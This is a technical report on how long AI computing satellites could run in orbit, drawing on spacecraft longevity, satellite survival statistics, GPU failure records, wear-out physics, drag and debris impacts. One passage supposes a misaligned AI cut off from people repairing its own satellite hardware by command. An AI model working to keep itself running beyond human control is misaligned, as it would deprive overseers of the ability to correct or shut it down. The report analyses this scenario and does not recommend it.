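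The best-documented example is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars with a Snapdragon 801, a processor made for mobile phones. NASA planned up to five flights in a month, but the helicopter made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024, when a hard landing broke its rotor blades but left the processor working. A tilt sensor failed in 2022, and engineers sent a software patch that substituted another sensor. That winter, the battery ran flat at night, so the electronics froze overnight and restarted each morning.

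Ingenuity had two advantages over an orbiting accelerator. The surface of Mars receives only about 8 rad a year, a twentieth of Forethought's figure for a shielded chip at 550 km, and the phone chip used a few watts. Sturdier chips also controlled its power and flight, much as they would in the hybrid designs engineers propose for AI satellites.

| Computer | Location | Time in use or since launch | Reported failures |
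|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceborne Computer-1 | Inside the space station | 1.8 years | 9 of 20 drives |
| Starcloud-1, H100 | Low Earth orbit | 13 months | None published; a second GPU failed during launch |
| Kepler, Jetson Orin | Low Earth orbit | 11 months | None published |
| Three-Body satellites | Low Earth orbit | 19 months | None published |
| Ingenuity, Snapdragon 801 | Mars | Nearly 3 years | Tilt sensor and rotor blades, but not the processor |

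### Spacecraft that lasted for decades

NASA launched Voyager 1 and 2 in 1977, and both are still sending data. Each probe's radioisotope generators supplied about 470 watts at launch. They now supply a little over 200 and lose about 4 watts a year. Engineers have kept the probes running on less power by switching off heaters and most of the instruments.

In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending a meaningless repeating pattern. The fault was in the computer that packages its data. That computer's backup had failed in 1981. In March 2024, engineers sent a command that prompted the computer to transmit its entire memory. They compared this with an earlier copy and found that one chip, holding about 3 per cent of the memory, had stopped working. They could not tell whether a particle had hit the chip or it had worn out.

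No other part of the memory had room for all the code from the dead chip, so the engineers split the code into pieces, stored them in several places and corrected every instruction that referred to the old addresses. Signals took 22.5 hours to travel each way, so the engineers waited nearly two days for the result of each attempt. The spacecraft resumed sending readable data about its condition in April, and all four remaining instruments were working again by June.

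Landsat 5, an American imaging satellite, went into orbit in March 1984 with a design life of three years and worked until 2013. Both motors that turned its solar array developed faults in 2005, but controllers found a way to keep pointing the array. The satellite also had extra propellant because NASA had planned to lower its orbit so that a space shuttle could collect it. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, the amateur radio satellite that started working again in 2002, has no thrusters, but it orbits at about 1,450 km, where there is almost no drag.

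Some geostationary satellites have also lasted for more than 30 years. Marisat-2, a communications satellite, worked from 1976 to 2008, and the GOES-3 weather satellite from 1978 to 2016. Their operators saved propellant by letting the orbits tilt. After GOES-3 lost its weather instruments, it could still relay data for the research station at the South Pole. The tilt made this possible, because a satellite directly above the equator is never visible from the pole.

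### How typical the survivors are

These spacecraft are famous because they lasted. To estimate how reliable satellites normally are, Castet and Saleh studied 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008 in *Satellite Reliability* (2009). In *Comparative Reliability of GEO, LEO, and MEO Satellites* (2009), Hiriart, Castet and colleagues grouped 1,488 of them by orbit to compare their reliability.

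| Orbit | Satellites | Failures that ended service | Survival after 1 year | Later survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 882 | 70 | 97% | About 95% after 6 years |
| Geostationary | 495 | 22 | 98.7% | 96.8% after 7 years, about 92.5% after 12 |

These figures come from a running survival estimate, which was multiplied at each failure by the share of satellites then in service that did not fail. Satellites retired in working order left the count without being recorded as failures. The 95 per cent is therefore the chance that a satellite has no fatal failure within six years. The share still in service after six years is lower, because some working satellites were retired.

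For low Earth orbit, Hiriart and colleagues fitted this curve:

*R*(*t*) = exp[−(*t* / 34,049)^0.347]

*R* is the share that survives *t* years. The 34,000 years sets the scale of a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens; it is not how long satellites last. About 2.6 per cent fail in the first year, but only about 0.2 per cent of the remaining satellites fail in the tenth. Satellites that survive the first year are therefore more reliable than new ones. The geostationary data also show wear-out, with more failures between the sixth and twelfth years.

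These numbers are too optimistic for computing satellites. They count only failures that ended a satellite's service, so a satellite with half its accelerators dead would count as still working. Most of the satellites also had electronics chosen for space. Grile, Bettinger and Schubert Kabban (2025), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020*, found that satellites launched from 2011 to 2020 were less reliable than those launched in the previous two decades. The many small, cheap satellites launched in those years probably explain part of the decline.

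Starlink is the best comparison for a mass-produced constellation. In January 2026 it had nearly 9,400 working satellites and only two dead ones in orbit, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX lowering orbits of 4,400 Starlink satellites for safety's sake*. These figures don't give a failure rate, because dead satellites leave the count when they burn up and SpaceX brings failing satellites down while they still respond to commands.

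Satellite retirements put an upper limit on the rate of fatal failures. SpaceX brought down 260 Starlink satellites between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting*, and took another 349 out of service, according to TechSpot. Together these are about 6 per cent of the fleet in six months, or 12 per cent a year. The true failure rate is likely to be much lower, because the design life is about five years and many of these satellites were probably just old. Engadget also mentions a fault that SpaceX found in 2024 in a group of first-version satellites. This is a typical common-cause failure, which is harder to deal with when nobody can launch a corrected design.

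### What made the old craft last

The old spacecraft had little heat to remove. Voyager weighed about 825 kg at launch and had 470 watts of power, or 0.6 watts per kilogram. Turyshev's 1 MW cluster uses 21 to 37 watts per kilogram, roughly 40 to 65 times as much. Voyager needs no coolant pumps, and a fault in one circuit seldom overheats the circuits around it. A computing satellite would have to give up most of its computing to run at such low power per kilogram.

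Their electronics were also simpler and tougher. Voyager's transistors are far larger than those in an AI accelerator, so they are harder for radiation to upset. A computing satellite can match this toughness only in its control electronics.

Spares that stay switched off have saved several missions. Voyager 2's main radio receiver failed in 1978, and the probe has used its backup ever since. In 2017, Voyager 1 successfully fired thrusters it had last used 37 years earlier. A computing satellite could also carry idle accelerators, pumps and converters, but its operator would have to pay to launch hardware that earns nothing at first. Companies that plan to replace a satellite after five years have little reason to carry such spares.

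The old spacecraft also had people on Earth who spent months on a single fault. A commercial operator might do the same for a fault that affected a whole constellation, but would probably abandon a satellite if it were the only one affected. A misaligned AI cut off from people would have to diagnose its own hardware. The Voyager and Landsat repairs needed only commands, so an AI could in principle make similar repairs, without the long wait for each reply. It would need detailed documentation of the hardware and a second computer that still worked. Hubble, which astronauts visited five times for repairs, shows how much physical repairs can extend a mission.

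### Propellant

Many satellites stop working only because they run out of propellant. The pull of the Sun and Moon tilts a geostationary satellite's orbit, and correcting the tilt takes a change in speed of about 50 metres per second each year, or 750 over 15 years. If the thrusters expel gas at 3,000 metres per second, the propellant for this makes up 1 − exp(−750 / 3,000), or 22 per cent, of the satellite's starting mass. A satellite without propellant stays in orbit but drifts, so its operator is supposed to move it out of the way before it runs out.

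In low orbit, the main job is to overcome drag. Turyshev's cluster, flying at 550 km with its arrays edge-on to the thin air, would need roughly 4.4 metres per second a year under average solar activity. Electric thrusters expel propellant at about 20,000 metres per second. For a 46-tonne cluster, the yearly amount is:

46,000 kg × 4.4 / 20,000 = about 10 kg

Twenty years of this would take 200 kg of propellant, less than 0.5% of the cluster's mass. At 400 km, the requirement rises to about 130 kg a year. Above 500 km, how long the propellant lasts is therefore mostly up to the designers, although the thrusters would also have to last that long.

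Avoiding collisions uses propellant too. According to Alta Grove, Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to 30 November 2025, or about 33 a year for each satellite. The manoeuvres are small, but choosing them requires accurate positions for other objects, which come mostly from radars on Earth and from other operators. A constellation that lost contact with the ground could have working thrusters but lack the position data needed to decide when to use them. The satellites in Google's tightly packed clusters would also need regular corrections to avoid each other.

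### How long a satellite stays up without thrust

For a circular orbit, the height lost to drag each second is:

ρ × *C* × (*A* / *m*) × √(*μr*)

ρ is the density of the air, *C* is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, *A* / *m* is the area facing the airflow divided by the mass, *μ* is the Earth's gravitational constant (3.99 × 10¹⁴), and *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre in metres. At 550 km, with average solar activity, ρ is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic metre. A tumbling satellite with Turyshev's proportions has about 0.06 square metres per kilogram, so it loses about 130 metres a day, or 48 km a year.

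The air's density nearly triples with every 60 km of descent. Because of this, the whole fall takes only about as long as the first 60 km would take at the starting speed, or 15 months. The same method gives the other times in this table:

| Starting altitude | Array edge-on to the air (0.01 m²/kg) | Tumbling (0.06 m²/kg) | Starcloud's planned satellites (0.22 m²/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 7 months | 1 month | 9 days |
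| 550 km | 7 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 650 km | About 35 years | 6 years | 20 months |

The last column uses the area-to-mass ratio from Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, a filing to the FCC. Compact satellites have ratios similar to the one in the first column. A satellite that has run out of propellant but can still point itself with reaction wheels and magnetic coils could therefore stay at a useful height years longer than one that tumbles. This advantage lasts only until its orbit drifts out of the dawn-dusk plane, after which an array that faces the Sun no longer stays edge-on to the air.

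A student satellite from Brown University showed that a larger surface area brings a satellite out of orbit sooner. It carried a drag sail and re-entered in August 2023, when similar satellites from the same launch were still at 450 km or higher, according to Brown University's *Satellite built by Brown students as low-cost way to reduce space junk* (2023).

How long a dead satellite takes to fall also depends heavily on the Sun. At 550 km, the air can be about four times its average density near a strong solar maximum and perhaps a fifth of the average at minimum. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering at SpaceX, said that a dead Starlink satellite takes more than four years to fall from 550 km at solar minimum, but only a few months from 480 km. SpaceX is lowering about 4,400 satellites to 480 km for this reason. Wall expects the next minimum around 2030. A satellite abandoned shortly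 before then would stay up longer than one abandoned in the mid-2030s, when the Sun should be active again.

Operators have badly overestimated how long their satellites would stay in low orbit. Shambaugh (2026), in *Validation of Satellite Lifetime Predictions at Leonid Space*, reports that the air there has been two to three times as dense in this solar cycle as scientists predicted. Capella Space lost six satellites after their expected life fell from three years to nine months. NASA's four TROPICS weather satellites re-entered after two and a half years, though planners had recently expected five or six.

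Shambaugh also tested his own predictions on 934 pieces of debris and other objects without working thrusters during their last year in orbit. The typical error was 6 days when he used the solar activity and drag that actually occurred, but 45.5 days when he had to forecast them. Lifetimes of many years are harder to predict because they depend on how active a future solar cycle is.

Higher orbits reduce drag but increase radiation. Starcloud calculates that a failed satellite would take 16.2 years to come down from 850 km, even with its large area. By Forethought's rule of thumb, a chip at that height absorbs about 1,500 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminium. If the satellite spent most of those years near its starting height, its chips could absorb over 20,000 rad, a higher dose than Google gave any Trillium chip.

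## Failure records of data centres on Earth and wear-out without radiation

Very few AI accelerators have flown in space, but operators on Earth run them by the tens of thousands and record what goes wrong. These records give the best available rates for faults not caused by radiation. Most of the records count interrupted jobs instead of dead chips, so they are easy to misread.

### Meta's 54 days with 16,384 GPUs

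The most widely used record comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the training, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. The other 419 had these causes:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
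| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as power supplies and network cards | 21 | 5% |
| Remainder | 9 | 2% |

The paper prints 30.1 per cent for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 per cent. Counting only the first two rows gives a yearly rate per GPU:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1 per cent

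This is almost certainly the source of the 9 per cent that Forethought assumes for orbit. Forethought says the figure covers chip deaths, latch-up and mechanical failures, but Meta's two rows account for all of it, which leaves no allowance for latch-up or any other hazard of space.

### Interruptions and dead chips

The calculation treats every interruption as a dead GPU, but a restart clears many of these faults. Supercomputer records show better how many GPUs die, because staff counted the parts they replaced. Bode, King and colleagues describe a machine at the University of Illinois with 4,228 NVIDIA GPUs in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*. In about eight years, its staff replaced 123 of them, or 0.36 per cent a year. Nearly a third of the GPU faults required a new GPU, and a reboot cleared the rest. Only 140 of the 1,525 processor faults were due to dead processors. Cray,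 the manufacturer, at first replaced every processor that faulted, but offline tests showed that most were fine. If a third of Meta's 220 faults were permanent, the calculated rate would fall from 9 to 3 per cent a year.

One bad machine can also interrupt a job many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all of these interruptions to seven servers.

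That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 record. If each server holds eight GPUs, faults in GPUs and their memory caused interruptions at a rate of about 3 per cent per GPU a year, a third of the earlier figure. Some faults that Meta listed under PCIe devices (parts on the server's internal data bus) were also in GPUs, and adding all of those would raise the rate to 5 per cent. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing particular faults and quickly removing faulty GPUs. A satellite can switch off a faulty GPU just as quickly but cannot replace it.

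Memory reliability has improved less than processor reliability. Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in the later job. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s with 96 GB of memory had uncorrectable errors 3.2 times as often as A100s with 40 GB. The larger memory explains most, but not all, of that increase.

Resets work only if something triggers them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of logs from Delta, another machine at Illinois. One GPU produced memory errors for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset it. The small control processors inside the GPUs also failed 2,136 times in total, and almost every failure left the GPU unusable until a reset or reboot.

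### Young hardware and old hardware

Turyshev writes a part's failure rate at age *t* as a sum of three terms:

*h*(*t*) = *a* × exp(−*t*/τ) + *b* + *c* × (*t*/*T*)ᵏ

The first term covers early failures, which decline over a time τ. The second is a constant background, and the third is wear-out, which grows with age. The size of each term depends on the kind of part.

Newer fleets show high failure rates early on that later fall. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's new AMD accelerators more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed memory faults and silent data corruption. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2 to 0.1 per cent. Machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found uncorrectable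 double-bit memory errors on only six of 848 GPUs, mostly during the testing phase.

Meta's H100s were probably fairly new during the 54 days, so the 9 per cent may include many early failures. A satellite builder could avoid some of these by running the hardware hard for months on the ground and rejecting weak units. Ground testing would not catch damage from the launch itself, such as cracked solder joints and loosened connectors.

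Wear-out can also come sooner than expected, as it did on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Titan had 18,688 GPUs of the same model as those in Blue Waters, many from the same manufacturing batch. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the GPUs failed less often than projected for more than two years. Failures began to rise in mid-2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, 23 per cent of the machine would fail in a year.

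The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the chip. Heat and age made the defect cause failures, and GPUs near the top of a rack, where the air was hotter, failed first. By July 2017, Titan had received 9,500 replacement GPUs. NVIDIA had stopped making the model, so there were not enough to replace every GPU. Zimmer and colleagues put the remaining losses at one node a day among the 9,500 new GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 old ones. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses Titan data in which 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had at least one failure of either of two common types in nearly seven years.

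| Fleet | Failures counted | Rate per GPU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | The same | 3 to 5% |
| Blue Waters | Replaced GPUs | 0.36% |
| Titan, old GPUs after 2017 | Lost nodes | 20% |
| Titan, new GPUs after 2017 | Lost nodes | 4% |

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month. This is probably the rate for whole servers. If each server has eight GPUs, it would correspond to 3 to 7.5 per cent per GPU a year, which is consistent with the rates in the other fleets.

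For well-cooled accelerators that have survived their first months, a permanent failure rate of 1 to 5 per cent a year seems more likely than 9 per cent. Any such estimate is weak, because a short record can miss a defect that appears later. On Titan, a 54-day record taken in 2014 would not have revealed the defect that would require half the GPUs to be replaced within three years. A similar defect could cause a common-cause failure in a fleet of identical satellites.

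The estimate also covers only the accelerators. On Earth a technician replaces a dead power supply, but in orbit it could leave every GPU in its server without power. If each of the 21 faults in Meta's other server parts had permanently disabled eight GPUs, Meta would have lost 168 GPUs, or another 7 per cent a year. That is an upper limit, because a restart would clear some of the faults and some parts have backups. Still, 9 per cent may be a reasonable planning figure for lost computing, even if it is too high for chip failures alone.

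### A sealed data centre under the sea

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a test of servers without human access. In 2018 Microsoft put 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and sank it about 35 metres deep off Orkney, Scotland. Seawater cooled the servers, and Microsoft brought them up in July 2020, after just over two years. For comparison, it ran similar servers on land.

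| | Servers compared | Failed | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea | 855 | 6 | 0.3% |
| On land | 135 | 8 | 2.8% |

The undersea servers failed about an eighth as often as those on land. With so few failures, the true ratio could lie between a third and a twenty-fourth, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of the difference. Microsoft suggested that the main reasons were the nitrogen atmosphere, which does not corrode metal as oxygen and moisture do, and the absence of people to bump the equipment. The cold sea also kept the temperature steady. The experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

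Like Natick's cylinder, a satellite has no people, oxygen or moisture inside. But Natick's servers sat in gas at normal pressure, which carried heat away from every part on the board. In a vacuum, a part overheats if it has no cold plate or metal path to the radiator. Natick's cylinder also used only about 240 kW, or less than 0.3 kW per server, while one Rubin GPU draws 1.8 kW. Natick is therefore good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without maintenance, but much weaker evidence about whether hot accelerators can run for ten years.

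### How hot electronics wear out

In electromigration, the flow of electrons through a chip's wires slowly pushes metal atoms along them. This leaves gaps that eventually break a wire, and the displaced metal can build up until it touches a neighbouring wire. A wire's life is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the current density, so running a chip at 80 per cent of its normal current makes its wires last about 1.6 times as long.

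Heat speeds up electromigration and most other chemical and physical ageing. The Arrhenius relation gives the increase in speed between two temperatures:

speed-up = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*E* is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move or react, and is typically 0.7 electronvolts. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If a chip runs at 85°C (358 K) instead of 70°C (343 K), the exponent is 0.99 and the chip ages 2.7 times as fast. A wire that would last ten years at 70°C lasts 3.7 years at 85°C. This faster ageing is a strong reason not to save radiator area by running the coolant 15 degrees hotter.

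Capacitors in power supplies often age by drying out. Many contain a liquid that slowly escapes through a rubber seal, and their life roughly halves for every 10°C rise in temperature. One rated for 5,000 hours at 105°C should last about 80,000 hours, or nine years, at 65°C. Designers of space hardware usually choose solid capacitors, which don't dry out.

Solder joints fail for a different reason. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree, and the board beneath it by about 16. At a distance of 25 mm from the centre of a large package, a 60-degree swing moves the two surfaces about 0.02 mm relative to each other. The solder between them bends each time and eventually cracks. The Coffin-Manson relation, which Turyshev uses for such joints, connects the strain to the number of cycles:

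Δε / 2 = *K* × (2*N*)ᶜ

Δε is the permanent strain in each cycle, *N* is the number of cycles to failure, and *K* and *c* come from tests. For solder, *c* is often about −0.5, and if strain is proportional to the temperature swing, doubling the swing cuts the number of cycles to a quarter. Suppose a joint survives 2,000 cycles of 100 degrees. It should then last this long:

| Case | Swing | Cycles a year | Cycles to failure | Years |
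|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit, computers always on | 10° | 1,400 | 200,000 | 143 |
| Shaded orbit, computers always on | 10° | 5,500 | 200,000 | 36 |
| Dawn-dusk orbit, off during eclipses | 40° | 1,400 | 12,500 | 9 |
| Shaded orbit, off during eclipses | 40° | 5,500 | 12,500 | 2.3 |
| Moon's equator, off and unheated at night | 150° | 12 | 890 | 74 |

The Moon's few large temperature swings do less damage than thousands of moderate ones, although deep cold can crack parts in ways this formula does not cover. In an orbit that passes through shadow, switching the computers off during every eclipse saves tonnes of batteries but could wear out the solder in just over two years.

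Miner's rule adds up damage from cycles of different sizes. A cycle that the joint could survive *N* times uses up 1/*N* of its life, and the joint fails when the total reaches 1. In a shaded orbit, a year with 5,500 swings of 10 degrees and 50 shutdowns of 80 degrees uses 5,500/200,000 + 50/3,125, or 4.4 per cent of the joint's life. The shutdowns account for more than a third of that. Chips also cool whenever they wait for work, so temperature cycles continue even in constant sunlight. Meta's GPUs often paused together during Llama 3 training, which could change the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Turyshev warns that radiation damage and the order of the cycles can both make Miner's rule inaccurate.

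Temperature cycles also loosen connectors. Cui and colleagues recorded 31 cases in which a GPU disappeared from its server's data bus, a fault they link to loose or heat-damaged contacts. Replaceable units need more connectors than a fully soldered board, so making a satellite repairable adds parts that can fail. Each insertion also wears the contacts, even when a robot's attempt fails.

Pumps and seals wear out even in a data centre on Earth. On Blue Waters, the original pump gaskets degraded and leaked refrigerant, and a leak could shut down four cabinets. Temperature swings of about 10 degrees in the water supply wore out valve controls. Faults in these liquid-cooling units stopped cabinets only ten times in eight years, but Bode and colleagues explain that staff caught many more faults early and eventually replaced every gasket and valve arm. Without this maintenance, failures of one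 type of gasket could have disabled much of the machine. The blowers that pushed air through the cabinets failed another ten times, and each failure shut down a cabinet almost at once.

### What vacuum and low orbit add

Plastics, glues and greases give off vapour in a vacuum, a process called outgassing. The vapour condenses on cold surfaces, where it can darken a radiator or cloud a laser lens. A standard test heats a material to 125°C in vacuum for 24 hours. The material usually passes if it loses no more than 1 per cent of its mass and the vapour that condenses weighs no more than 0.1 per cent of its original mass. Data-centre boards do not have to pass this test, but builders can bake the hardware before launch to drive off much of the vapour.

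Ordinary lubricants also evaporate, which is a problem for reaction wheels, array motors and robot joints. Special oils and dry coatings last longer, but a dry coating wears away with use. A coolant pump can avoid the problem if the coolant lubricates the bearings.

Tin plating can grow whiskers, hair-thin crystals up to several millimetres long that can bridge two contacts. In air, a whisker usually melts like a fuse, but in vacuum it can turn into a metal vapour that carries a far larger current and destroys the circuit. Investigators blamed whiskers for the loss of a control processor on the Galaxy IV communications satellite in 1998. The backup processor had already failed, so the satellite was lost. A few per cent of lead in the tin largely prevents whiskers, but most commercial electronics have been lead-free since the 2000s.

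Thin gas insulates much less well than a hard vacuum. At less than a hundredth of normal air pressure, about 330 volts can be enough to start an arc across a gap of a few millimetres. Trapped air, outgassing or a coolant leak can create a pocket of thin gas around a high-voltage cable. Turyshev gives an example of a 400-volt power line whose capacitors store 800 joules, enough to damage a connector or a robot's gripper, so a robot has to let the line discharge before unplugging anything. The 50-volt supply on a server board is much safer in this respect.

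Low orbit also contains atomic oxygen, single atoms that sunlight has split from ordinary oxygen molecules. A satellite runs into them at more than 7 km per second, and they erode exposed plastic:

depth = *Y* × *F* / ρ

*Y* is the mass each atom removes, *F* is the number of atoms that hit each square centimetre, and ρ is the density of the plastic. At 550 km with average solar activity, a surface facing the airflow is hit by roughly 2 × 10²⁰ atoms per square centimetre a year. This removes about 0.006 mm a year from polyimide, the plastic in many thermal blankets, so a typical 0.025 mm film would be gone in about four years. Glass and most metal oxides resist the erosion, and a thin coating of glass protects plastic until something scratches it. Cable insulation, blankets, flexible solar arrays and robot covers are vulnerable, while the accelerators are protected by their box.

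### Which way the balance falls

Some causes of failure in data centres on Earth would be absent in orbit. Forethought lists dust, humidity and temperature changes from air conditioning, and Natick's results suggest that removing such stresses can greatly reduce failures. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that facility and environmental faults made up 13 per cent of maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, while hardware accounted for 41 per cent and software for 46 per cent. Operating in orbit could remove many of the facility faults and some of the hardware faults, but launch, vacuum and eclipses would cause new ones.

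No fleet of high-power accelerators has aged in vacuum, so nobody knows whether the gains outweigh the losses. Operators could learn part of the answer on the ground by running accelerators in vacuum chambers. If 300 of them ran for a year without a failure, the failure rate in those conditions would be below 1 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. A one-year test would still be too short to reveal a defect like Titan's.

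## Observed damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris

Micrometeoroids and orbital debris damage only the parts of a satellite they hit. Micrometeoroids are natural grains that orbit the Sun, and orbital debris is man-made material such as paint flakes and fragments of broken satellites. Debris often strikes at around 10 km per second, fast enough for a grain a millimetre across to pierce a metal wall. The computers sit in compact boxes, so most of the hits land on their radiators and solar arrays, which cover thousands of square metres.

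### From particles to expected leaks

The expected number of damaging hits is

*N* = *F* × *A* × *t*

The expected number of damaging hits is *N* = *FAt*, where *F* is the flux (the number of damaging particles that cross each square metre in a year), *A* is the exposed area in square metres and *t* is the time in years. If hits are independent, the chance of no damaging hits is exp(−*N*). Doubling the area doubles *N* and squares this chance, so 90 per cent falls to 81 per cent.

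The relevant flux depends on how large a particle must be to do damage. *NASA Input on Fluid lines to Vulnerability Report* (Christiansen, Lyons and Miller, 2018) describes tests in which NASA fired pellets at copies of the space station's steel coolant tubes, whose walls are 0.71 mm thick. At 7 km per second, an aluminium pellet of about 0.4 mm was enough to pierce a bare tube. With a thin insulating blanket held 1 cm from the tube, piercing it took a pellet of about 1.1 mm, because the blanket shatters the pellet and the pieces spread out before they reach the tube. A blanket touching the tube helped much less.

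Small gains in toughness matter because large particles are rare. In the station's orbit, debris flux falls about a hundredfold between 1 and 2 mm, according to Hyde, Lear and Cline, in *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station* (MMOD stands for micrometeoroids and orbital debris). They combined NASA's debris model, ORDEM 3.2, with its meteoroid model, MEM 3, to estimate the risk to each part of the station. For a 2.26-square-metre section of hull on Soyuz capsules, docked for a total of 8.25 years between 2001 and 2009, they expected 0.0642 penetrations:

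*F* = 0.0642 / (2.26 × 8.25) = 0.0034 per square metre per year

Turyshev's 1 MW cluster has 2,500 square metres of radiator, so it would take about 8.6 such hits a year. Most would miss the coolant tubes, which lie behind 4 per cent of the panel if they are 4 mm wide, as in the station's radiators, and 10 cm apart. The table gives the same calculation for two tougher sections of hull.

| Smallest particle that gets through (aluminium / steel) | Flux per m² a year | Holes a year in 2,500 m² | Coolant leaks a year | Chance of no leak in ten years |
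|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm / 0.9 mm | 0.0034 | 8.6 | 0.34 | 3% |
| 1.8 mm / 1.1 mm | 0.0015 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 22% |
| 3.8 mm / 2.1 mm | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 95% |

The sizes are for head-on hits at 7.5 km per second. The third section is on a different part of the station, so its position explains some of the drop. A tube no tougher than the insulated ones in NASA's tests would leak several times as often as the first row implies. Tubes in the middle of a honeycomb panel are better protected because the honeycomb tends to steer fragments away from them.

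The station's record is only a weak check on the models. Hyde and colleagues expect 1.54 critical penetrations between 1998 and 2030, which implies a 79 per cent chance of at least one and a 21 per cent chance of none. None was known by April 2025, which would not be surprising even if the models are right. Uncertainty in the debris flux alone could put the chance of at least one anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent.

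The flux is much less certain at higher altitudes. For debris smaller than a few millimetres, NASA's ORDEM model relies on impact marks on the Space Shuttle, which never flew much above 600 km. The true flux of small debris at 824 km could be ten times higher or lower than the model's, according to *Joint Polar Satellite System (JPSS) Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris (MMOD) Assessment* (Squire, Cooke and colleagues, 2015). *Flux Comparison of MASTER-8 and ORDEM 3.1 Modelled Space Debris Population* (Horstmann, Manis and colleagues) compares ORDEM with the European Space Agency's MASTER model. For a sun-synchronous orbit at 800 km, the two differ by a factor of 2.3 for debris of 1 cm and larger. For debris of 1 mm and larger, ORDEM's densities in low orbit are up to a hundred times higher than MASTER's. The Shuttle's retirement in 2011 ended the supply of large surfaces returned from orbit.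 Uncertainty is greatest near 1 mm, the size that matters most for spacecraft, according to *ORDEM 4.0* (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025).

### What returned surfaces look like

Every large surface that has come back from orbit has had many small craters. Inspectors found more than 30,000 on the Long Duration Exposure Facility, a bus-sized satellite that spent almost six years in orbit before a Shuttle retrieved it in 1990. The largest was about 5 mm across. Solar arrays that astronauts brought back from the Hubble telescope in 1993 and 2002 had more than a hundred holes all the way through them but had still been supplying power.

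Squire and colleagues count 640 impact marks on the Shuttle's radiators, which had 117 square metres exposed for the equivalent of 1.87 years in orbit. That is 2.9 marks per square metre a year, so a 2,500-square-metre radiator would collect about 20 a day. Nearly all would be harmless. The largest impact on the Shuttle's radiators came in August 2007, when a particle went through a panel and the insulation beneath it, according to *STS-118 Radiator Impact Damage*. Another particle later hit a coolant tube that NASA had reinforced with an extra layer of metal. Christiansen, Hyde and colleagues (2023) say in *Risks from Small Orbital Debris* that without this layer the tube would have leaked and the mission would have ended early.

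### Leaks and their disputed causes

In December 2022, the Soyuz MS-22 capsule lost its coolant while docked to the station. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a micrometeoroid for a hole about 0.8 mm wide and sent an empty capsule to bring the crew home. A Progress cargo ship lost its coolant two months later, and Roscosmos again blamed an outside impact. In October 2023, a backup radiator on the station's Nauka module leaked, but NASA reported that the main radiator still gave full cooling. Christiansen and colleagues calculate that a steel particle 0.36 mm across could have made the 1.3 mm hole in the backup radiator, but they say only that an impact is possible.

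A shared manufacturing fault is a reasonable alternative to impacts as the explanation for three leaks in ten months, although Roscosmos rejected it. If impacts caused such leaks once a decade on average, the chance of three in any given ten months would be about 1 in 11,000. This figure exaggerates the coincidence because the ten months were picked after the leaks had happened. Impacts may also have been more likely than usual, since Russia had added to the debris by destroying its Cosmos 1408 satellite in November 2021.

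A radiator can fail without being hit. One of the International Space Station's American cooling loops ran at half capability for 16 years while engineers investigated a damaged radiator, according to NASA's *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function*. The lessons concern microscopic leaks in the tubing, which better tests before launch could have caught. By contrast, Bergin (2014), in *NASA evaluating MMOD strike damage on ISS radiator panel*, reports a 30 cm puncture in the cover of another station radiator, apparently with no leak.

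### Strikes on arrays, mirrors and windows

In August 2016 a particle a few millimetres across hit a solar array on Sentinel-1A, a European radar satellite at about 700 km. The satellite's power dropped slightly and its orientation shifted. Pictures from an onboard camera showed a damaged patch about 40 cm wide, but the satellite kept working.

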